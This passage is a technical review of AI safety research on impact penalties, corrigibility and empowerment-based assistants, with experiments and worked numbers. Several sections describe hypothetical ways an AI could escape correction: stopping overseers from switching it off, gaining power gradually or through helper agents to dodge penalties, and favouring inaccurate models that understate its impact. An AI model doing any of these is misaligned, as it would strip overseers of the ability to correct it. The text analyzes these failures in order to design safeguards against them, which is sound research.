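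Very few people may be in a position where they need to be vigilant. Clark notes that an AI with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to kill people, but might still have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Suppose 100 people can shut down a system that serves a million. If the system adds up everyone's welfare equally, making those 100 people dependent or misinformed reduces the total by at most one part in 10,000, even if it ruins their lives. Adding up everyone's ability to pursue goals would have the same weakness.

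Clark's argument assumes that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. An AI that was unsure of its goal, or expected to make mistakes in pursuing it, would lose that benefit by disabling its overseers, and the loss would not shrink as the population grew. Carey and Everitt reach a related result for an AI that is sufficiently uncertain about a person's values. Unless it shuts down every time, it must keep the person vigilant and follow their requests in order to shut down whenever it should. Designers who can't count on that uncertainty would have to protect the overseers' ability to intervene as a separate requirement, so that benefits to everyone else can't outweigh it.

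## Penalising an agent for changing what can be achieved

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) rewards an AI for its task and penalises it when an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. AUP measures the AI's own ability, so a designer can use it without modelling the people it is meant to protect. Turner and colleagues proposed AUP in 2019 for designers who expect to write the wrong reward function and correct it later.

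### Working out the penalty

The designer first picks auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ. These represent goals that the agent will not actually pursue, and they can simply assign a random number to each state. The agent learns a Q-function for each one. Q_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for R_i. This is the attainable utility for that goal if the agent's next action is a.

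In a small environment, the agent can learn all the Q-functions from the same experience. After each step from s to s′, it moves every Q_i(s, a) towards

R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(s′, a′), taking the best next action a′.

To judge an action, the agent compares each of its Q-values with the Q-value of doing nothing, written ∅. It adds up the absolute differences, divides by its total ability if it does nothing, and subtracts the result from the task reward R:

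R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The number λ sets how severe the penalty is. Because of the division, doubling all the auxiliary rewards makes no difference.

Suppose a robot in the reliable hall has to stop a draught from room C. It can weld the door shut, which stops the draught completely, or lay a mat against the door, which works almost as well. The auxiliary goals are for the robot itself to be in A, B or C, and we ignore discounting.

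| Action | Q-values for A, B and C | Scaled penalty | Task reward | Total at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lay the mat | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weld the door | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.78 |

The robot lays the mat, although nobody told it that welding doors is bad. It would weld the door only if λ were below 0.3.

### Why gains count as well as losses

If a robot in the locked hall picks up a key to C, it can reach three rooms instead of two. AUP penalizes this gain as much as a loss of the same size. That seems odd, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at the task they really wanted done.

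The penalty covers gains as well as losses because designers also need to be able to correct the agent. Suppose someone is about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so preventing the shutdown counts as a gain. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this. Penalising gains also discourages the agent from gathering power at people's expense.

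AUP discourages some helpful acts. Suppose the robot repairs the doors of the unreliable hall, which would help everyone. Its own attainable utility for each room rises from 0.8 to 1. The changes total 0.6 and the scale is 2.4, so the scaled penalty is 0.25.

The formula also has a flaw when effects take time. Q_i(s, ∅) assumes that the agent does nothing now but acts as well as possible from the next step onwards. If the agent could still block the switch one step later, waiting barely lowers this value, so the penalty for blocking the switch now almost disappears. Turner and colleagues fix this with rollouts. The agent uses a model of its environment to predict what follows if it acts once and then does nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. An agent that blocks the switch stays on in the first case but is switched off in the second, so the penalty is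 large. This fix requires the agent to have an accurate model.

### What to compare the action with

Doing nothing at the current step is only one possible baseline. Each of the three main baselines gives the agent a reason to do something its designers wouldn't want.

| Baseline | What the agent compares its situation with | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes made by others |
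| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful work |
| Inaction at this step | The world if the agent skips its next action | Ignoring harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to illustrate the problem with taking the starting state as the baseline. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalised for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to take it off the belt.

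Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent gets a reward for rescuing it. Because the vase would have smashed without the agent, the agent is penalised at every step that the vase stays whole. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

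When the baseline is inaction at this step, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to reverse the rescue. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline for AUP. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues found a problem with it. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout penalizes the agent for this when it opens the door. Once the door is open, though, the baseline includes the broken vase, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

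So agents should undo some of their own effects but not others. Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring impact against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and giving a task reward that continues for as long as the result lasts. An agent that earns 1 at every step while the vase is whole has no reason to smash it. This is sensible for rescuing vases, but the designer must specify which results should last. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an effect long afterwards can do serious harm, because other people will have made plans around it.

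Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Naiff and Goel point out that a self-driving car that stops steering on a bend will crash. Random events cause another problem. If there is a 10% chance that a visitor will come in and knock over a vase, Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone when that would happen, and otherwise to avoid breaking the vase. The agent would have to know which case it was in, and they do not see how it could know this outside a simulation.

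### Experiments in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each designed to induce one kind of mistake: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters recorded a penalty of 2, hidden from the agent, for making the mistake.

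They trained a version without rollouts for 6,000 episodes, using 30 random auxiliary reward functions, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. Most of the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The table shows which agents achieved the best available result. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues had proposed, penalises lost access to states.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
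|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

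Relative reachability did worse than AUP because it penalised only losses and used inaction from the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices. The results are therefore evidence about baselines and about penalising gains, but don't show that random goals are better than reachability. The unpenalised agent passed the last two tests because it had no penalty to avoid by meddling.

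As few as five random reward functions were enough for the agent to avoid the mistake with the crate. If abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the designers would have needed a huge number before one happened to resemble "don't jam the crate". Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that such abilities rise and fall together.

The weight λ also had an upper limit. Reaching the goal square ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1 and the total reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

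In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for still being able to do some unknown later task. The agent gets credit for a later task only as far as it could also have been done after following a default policy, such as doing nothing from the start. Without randomness, the credit for task i is

min(V_i(s), V_i(s′)),

where s is the agent's state and s′ is the default one. The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, since the customer would have eaten it by default. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such environments no policy earns a larger total bonus than the default one, so the bonus alone never rewards interference.

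In their tests, the agent took the sushi in every episode without the default policy and never took it with the policy. They also tried a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. This failed when a box blocked the way, because pushing the box in any direction made the starting state unreachable and lost the agent its whole bonus. The agent therefore took the shortest route and jammed the box in a corner. The agent that considered later tasks pushed the box aside.

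The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the calculation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

### SafeLife

These grids were tiny. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), they wrote that AUP needed more research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

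A SafeLife agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns earn nothing, and the agent can wreck them just by walking past. Turner and colleagues scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had not interfered. Disturbing one pattern added about 4 to the side-effect score.

SafeLife has billions of states, so the agent could not learn values for rewards attached to each one. It explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning a Q-function for it and the last 3.9 million learning the task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Raising λ gradually let the agent learn the task before side effects were heavily penalised. When the penalty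 was too large early in training, the agent avoided it by doing nothing.

The next table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

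Turner and colleagues also tested an agent penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value. This agent caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing patterns and when building among more green cells, but it earned less reward. Little changed on its own in those tasks, so the penalty was close to the side-effect score. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. That fits Turner's argument against measuring how much the world changes.

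The results varied with the levels. In a second set of experiments on the easiest building task, the same AUP settings gave 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% in the first set. The main comparison also tested agents on levels they had trained on, but AUP still reduced side effects when every episode used a new level.

Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what had happened in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They also suspected that the penalty sped up learning by giving the agent an extra hint about the task. If so, some of the gain in reward did not come from the agent being more cautious.

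### A penalty, a limit or a strict order

Krakovna and colleagues use an omelette to explain why they prefer penalising irreversible actions to forbidding them. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't break eggs, however much people want the omelette. An agent that is only penalised can break the eggs when the omelette is worth it, but still has reason not to walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

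But a penalty is safe only if catastrophes have much higher impact scores than useful plans. Suppose a sensible plan has a task value of 0.6 and an impact of 1, a catastrophic plan has a task value of 1 and an impact of 10, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. If the penalty is λ times the impact, the sensible plan is best for any λ between about 0.04 and 0.6. Turner advised starting with a penalty severe enough that the system does nothing, then relaxing it slowly until the system does something useful. That works here because the system switches to the sensible plan once λ falls below 0.6, and wouldn't choose the catastrophic one until λ fell below about 0.04.

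Suppose the measure underestimates the catastrophe's impact as 1.5. As the designer lowers λ, the catastrophe becomes better than doing nothing at λ = 0.67, but the sensible plan does so only at λ = 0.6, so no value of λ selects the sensible plan.

A limit would still work in this case, because a system that must choose the most valuable plan with an impact of at most 1.2 would pick the sensible one. But the system has no reason to stay well below the limit, so it would accept an impact of 1.2 to raise the task value from 0.6 to 0.61. Someone also has to choose the limit, and Naiff and Goel doubt that designers can find a safe setting by trial, because the change from useless to harmful may be sudden and the system may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't.

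*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) removes the trade-off by ranking five objectives for an AI assistant in strict order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and doing its task. The impact objective adapts AUP to an assistant that cannot observe everything. It compares the auxiliary rewards the assistant expects after acting with those it expects after doing nothing.

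Nayebi turns the order into a weighted sum. Each objective has a limited range, so if the weights are far enough apart, no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the task is worth between −B and B, and the smallest non-zero impact penalty is c, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, it must be more than 200 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as c shrinks, so Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to fixed steps or ignoring very small ones.

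Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an assistant always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. If training only approximates the objectives, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error.

The theorem for many rounds is much less useful. It requires every safety margin in the weights to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score for a round. One of these margins is always smaller than the weight on low impact, while the largest total is more than 4.5 times that weight. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 0.1, so the assistant must value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

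An assistant that strictly ranks low impact above its task will also fail to make the omelette if any auxiliary goal requires whole eggs, because it will not break them. The designer has to work out in advance what the task will affect and choose auxiliary goals that don't depend on those things.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

Designers could also let the weight change in response to mistakes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers, such as small language models, score each action that a stronger system is considering. The penalty adds up how far each score is from the same overseer's score for a designated cautious action. The system subtracts λ times this penalty from the action's usefulness and picks the best total. After each step, it updates the weight:

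new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the result was, α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η scales each adjustment. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps reverse the increase from one violation.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over n steps is at most

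α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the system always picks the cautious action. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. If λ̄ is 1 and λ₀ is 0, a target of 10% guarantees at most 21% after 100 steps and about 11% after 1,000. The proof assumes that the cautious action never causes a loss and that the system learns the true loss after each step.

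They tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, with five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
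| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets, both in the games and in a test on coding tasks. Caution reduced the reward only slightly in the first game, but in the second a 10% target reduced it by almost a quarter. The games were also a favourable test, because the cautious action was whichever one Sonnet had judged to involve the fewest violations, and Sonnet's judgments also determined the losses. Few real settings offer such a reliable fallback.

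Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter, and any step that harmed an animal was a violation. Both methods had violation rates of about 22.5%, but the adjustable method earned a total reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. In a winter trial, the agent with the fixed penalty stood still for up to 33 steps. The adjustable agent visited nearly twice as many squares but harmed more animals.

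The adjustable method takes its form from AUP, but it does not have to measure ability. In the games, the overseers scored harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, which are particular values. The weight also rises only after something has gone wrong. This suits frequent, minor harms, but Overman and Bayati accept that it protects poorly against very rare catastrophes.

### What the penalty misses

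An agent can have a low penalty and still do great harm if its auxiliary goals have little to do with what people care about. The robot that stopped the draught considered only which rooms it could enter itself, so it could have smashed everything in all three rooms without penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested first training an agent on related jobs, such as handling vases and cleaning, and then using the Q-functions it learned. The agent would then be penalised for breaking vases and making messes. But the designer would have chosen those jobs because people care about vases and clean floors.

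An agent can also incur a much smaller total penalty by gaining ability in small steps than all at once. If its total ability over its auxiliary goals increases a hundredfold in a single step, the scaled penalty is 99. If its ability grows by 1% at a time, the penalty is 0.01 per step and only about 4.6 over the 463 steps needed, because the agent divides each penalty by an ability that keeps growing. A fixed scale would remove this advantage.

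Helper agents are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot builds a second robot that also wants to stop draughts but doesn't take orders from the first. The first robot's ability hardly changes, so its penalty is small, while the second can gather keys, tools and money without any penalty. Naiff and Goel, drawing on work by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, note that this evades a penalty on gaining ability but not a penalty on losing it. If the second robot locked the first in a room, the first would lose ability and be penalised. Persuading a person to do the work would evade the penalty on gaining ability in much the same way.

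A penalty on changes to the world would count what the helper does. One such proposal tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalises differences from what would have happened without the AI. This approach brings back the problem of deciding which changes matter.

Naiff and Goel also point out that the agent calculates its impact using its own model of the world. A model that predicts few consequences gives a lower penalty, so the agent has a reason to prefer such a model, even an inaccurate one.

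### Objective, safe and useful

Designers want an impact measure that prevents catastrophes and still lets the system do valuable work, without using information about human values, but it is hard to have all three at once. Suppose a system could either cure a common disease or spread it. Both would greatly change what people and the system itself could achieve, so a penalty on changes in either direction might be about the same for both. A penalty severe enough to stop the system from spreading the disease would then also prevent the cure. To allow only the cure, the designer has to build into the measure the fact that people would rather be healthy.

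The conflict is milder for modest jobs, such as carrying a box across a room, which have far less impact than any catastrophe. It is worst for the ambitious projects that make people want very capable systems.

Naiff and Goel would give up some objectivity and have systems learn from people which changes matter. They think this is easier than learning what people value, since Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed, despite their opposed values, that invading Poland was a major event. If people disagree, the designer can count an act as high-impact when anyone considers it so. This may overestimate impact, but that makes the system less useful, not more dangerous. This seems the most promising way to keep a general penalty, although a system that avoids every act anyone considers high-impact may not be able to do much.

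By 2020, Turner favoured penalising an agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward, rather than using random goals. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve the problem of side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, but only for systems less capable than humans. He thought it 70% likely that unaligned goals cause catastrophes through power-seeking and, if so, 85% likely that an agent which pursued its goal without gaining power would avoid them. Together these estimates imply a roughly 60% chance that the idea is sound, but he gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula exists that prevents catastrophe.

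Turner and colleagues had warned in the SafeLife paper that developers might cut corners if the penalty made their systems perform worse. Competition between firms was also a reason for Turner's doubts in 2021. In his 2022 dissertation, he presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and said he had no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

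## Training an assistant to increase a person's ability

Attainable utility preservation limits an AI system's own ability and relies on this to preserve people's ability. Other researchers use the person's ability directly as the assistant's reward. The assistant is not told what the person wants and does not try to infer it.

In most research on assistance, the robot watches what a person does, infers a goal and helps them reach it. This goes wrong when people behave in ways the robot's model doesn't allow for, or when their real goal isn't among those it considers. A robot rewarded for increasing the person's ability also gives a different kind of help. If heavy objects block a corridor, it clears them so the person can walk through, while a robot that has inferred where the person is going can carry them there.

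### From counting futures to learning them

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a constant, to a robot's usual reward, which might include a penalty for collisions. They first tried this on a grid where heavy blocks penned in a simulated person who always headed straight for a goal square. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. To estimate empowerment, it simulated 1,000 possible futures, counted the different arrangements of person and blocks that resulted, and took the logarithm of that count.

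The table compares this robot with robots that knew or inferred the goal, across 100 trials with random goals. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| What the robot does | Success from a corner | Success from the centre | Steps from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two wrong candidates | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
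| Infers it from every square on the grid | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was the best method when the list of goals was short and included the right one. Otherwise the robot sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and gave no further clues, and nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. The empowerment robot was slower but never got stuck like this.

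Counting futures doesn't work in a continuous world, because almost every simulated future ends in a slightly different place. Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the final positions in a few random simulations. This is quick to compute, but it measures the spread of outcomes whether or not the person's choices cause it. If people choose at random, the reliable hall, the unreliable hall and a hall that ignores their choice all send a third of them to each room, so all three have the same variance.

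The variance was still useful in a user study with Lunar Lander, a video game in which players struggle to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twenty people played alongside a software copilot that could override their controls. The copilot earned reward for landing at the target but was not given the target's location. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with this copilot and 33% of the time when its reward also included a small bonus for variance. They said the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They also reported more control, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

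The bonus helped because a steady lander is easier to steer. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps every landing site available, so an assistant rewarded mainly for the options a person has can have a reason to stop them from using any.

Du's robot needed a simulator of its environment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They rewarded it for the number of states another agent, the leader, could reach within n steps, or for the entropy of the leader's later state. The version that needed the least computation used the entropy of the leader's next action.

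In one test, only the helper could work the switch that opened a door between the leader and an apple. A helper that looked far enough ahead learned to hold the door open. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. A helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few moves available inside, but a helper that looked further ahead did not block it.

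The version that needs less computation did well in larger games. In a game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to pick it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect they did better because they had more to learn from, since the leader's options change at every step while being caught is rare.

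Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the approach work in more complicated settings. They used effective empowerment, the mutual information between what a person does now and the state at some random later time, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. Mutual information is an average of

log [ P(later state | action) / P(later state) ].

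Contrastive learning can estimate this ratio without a simulator. A neural network learns to distinguish real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched pairs. To do this well, it has to learn how much more likely the later state becomes once the action is known. The resulting assistant beat earlier methods on a harder version of the block-moving grid and could also help in Overcooked, a game about two cooks sharing a kitchen.

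Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the average reward people obtain. The proof assumes that people tend to pick better actions over worse ones, that every state is reachable, and that people's goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is the least realistic, since most states of the world are ones nobody wants.

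Using people's actual behaviour makes both of these later measures easier to compute, but the results can mislead when people know what they want. Suppose someone in the reliable hall wants A and, being slightly careless, chooses it 91% of the time. The entropy of their choice is 0.53 bits. If the robot wrecks A so that all three rooms are equally worthless to them, they choose at random and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. An assistant trained to increase this entropy would be rewarded for making people indifferent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) also points out that nearly all of this work considered a single assistant and a single user, or treated anyone else as an adversary.

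### Writing only the predictable part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. These assistants often start well but then suggest a long block of code that rests on a wrong assumption. The programmer accepts it and then has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that stops when it reaches a decision the programmer should make.

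The state is the program written so far. The assistant suggests some text, and the programmer accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished, then types some more. When the programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it has little influence on how the program turns out. The programmer's empowerment is low at that moment, so the assistant may as well do the typing. Once the predictable text ends, several continuations are plausible, and the programmer's choice among them matters.

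The mathematical argument starts from effective empowerment, with the programmer's next token (a word or part of a word) as the action:

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text) ≤ H(next token).

Every term also depends on the text so far. Entropy can't be negative, so dropping the subtracted term leaves an upper bound on empowerment. If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and the programmer's empowerment must be low too. Nobody knows the true probabilities of what a programmer will type, so Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy as −log₂ of the probability a language model gave to the token that actually came next. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all possible tokens, so an estimate from a single token is rough.

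Each training example comes from a finished program cut at a random point. The assistant learns to write only the longest stretch after the cut whose total −log₂ probability is below a threshold η. The invented example below uses η = 0.32, so the whole suggestion must have a probability above about 80%.

| Token after the cut | Its probability | Probability of the suggestion so far | Total, bits |
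|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.61 |

The assistant learns to suggest the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The total grows with each token, so a long run of fairly predictable tokens eventually reaches the limit too. The model that supplies the probabilities receives the code but not the problem the code is meant to solve, so text counts as predictable only if it can be predicted from the code alone. The method needs no human ratings or record of which suggestions people accepted.

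### What happened when programmers used it

The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming questions. A language model wrote the solutions, which could be right or wrong, in place of a human author. In the main tests, language models also simulated the programmer, on 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The simulated programmer could add up to 10 tokens at a time for up to 50 rounds. The assistants used for comparison were the same models without this training, with or without a cap on suggestion length, and models trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of programs that passed every test.

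| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained with the threshold | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first every time, although its two-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over one kind of baseline, but that is about the size of the largest gap in the results (28.2% against 9.7%), and most of the others are much smaller.

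Short suggestions were accepted more often but were less useful. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the programmer, accepted 54% of suggestions from an untrained Llama assistant limited to 10 tokens, compared with 32% from the one trained with the threshold. But only 15.6% of the programs written with the untrained assistant passed. No comparison included the programmer working alone, so the results show which assistant was better but not how much any of them helped.

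Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with the threshold, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

| Result | Trained with the threshold | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
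| People who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

All of these differences favour the trained assistant, but the difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Most people evidently preferred an assistant that interrupted less and left them less to clean up. Ellis and colleagues did not report whether people solved more of the problem with the trained assistant, which would be a more direct test of their ability.

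The two studies also tested different assistants. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues set η to 4 for the human participants, which allows any suggestion with a probability above about 6%. The assistant that achieved good pass rates with simulated programmers used the 80% limit, so it guessed much less freely.

### What a likelihood threshold leaves out

The original idea was to bring about situations in which a person can do more, but the threshold doesn't compare situations. In the hall, this assistant would walk the person along the part of the corridor that everyone uses and stop in front of the doors. This saves effort and leaves the choice of door to the person, but the assistant would never unlock door C, because people don't predictably walk through locked doors. Similarly, it can't introduce a programmer to a library they would never have thought of using.

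The bound also sets only an upper limit on how much a token can matter, which is low when the token is predictable. An unpredictable token may still not matter. A programmer's choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name is hard to guess and changes nothing, but the assistant stops for it just as it stops for a choice between two algorithms.

The method still involves inferring what people want, though cautiously. Predicting someone's next line of code requires some idea of what they are trying to do, and the assistant is instructed to "infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be". It sensibly limits itself to guesses that are very likely to be right.

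Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act for a person whenever the person's next action is predictable. The difference between what people predictably do and what they would choose on reflection would then matter more. If a person wants A but always picks B out of habit, an agent following the threshold would take them to B every day and remove the moment at the doors when they might have noticed the mistake.

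### Rewarding success instead of influence

An assistant that maximized empowerment properly would have a different fault. Suppose it can either unlock C or install a panel with 1,000 settings for the colour of the lights. Unlocking C raises the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58, while the panel raises it to almost 11, so the assistant installs the panel.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) proved in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this can happen, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They also defined goal revelation as the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. High goal-based power guarantees some revelation, and revelation can never exceed empowerment, but neither guarantee works in reverse. If someone rewires the hall so that choosing A leads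 to B, B to C and C to A, and people go on trusting the signs, an observer can still work out what everyone wanted, even though nobody gets it.

In simulations of random one-step environments, the three measures agreed on the best state about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment guarantees anything about attainment, though they don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself.

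Heitzig and Potham have worked out how a robot would behave if its objective were people's long-term goal-based power. The robot maximizes this power softly, so it usually picks better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. With the simplest setting, an action that gives people one more bit of power than another is twice as likely to be chosen. They chose soft maximization because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the measure might sacrifice those aspects.

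In 2025, Heitzig and Potham ran one small experiment. A robot shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The results below on menus, confirmation, commitments and off switches are calculations for toy models, and Heitzig and Potham have not tested any of them experimentally.

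### Menus, confirmations and promises

Suppose the robot can offer a person k options, each of which achieves a different goal. The person picks imperfectly, with a skill parameter β, so the right option is e^β times as likely as each wrong one. The chance of picking correctly is therefore e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and goal-based power is

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [ e^β / (e^β + k − 1) ].

Each extra option raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives

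k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options offered | Chance of picking correctly | Goal-based power at ζ = 2, bits | Sum of the chances over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 6.9 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 16.9 |

The best menu has about 6 options at β = 2 and 54 at β = 4. A person offered this menu gets the wrong option almost half the time, which most people would not consider a manageable choice.

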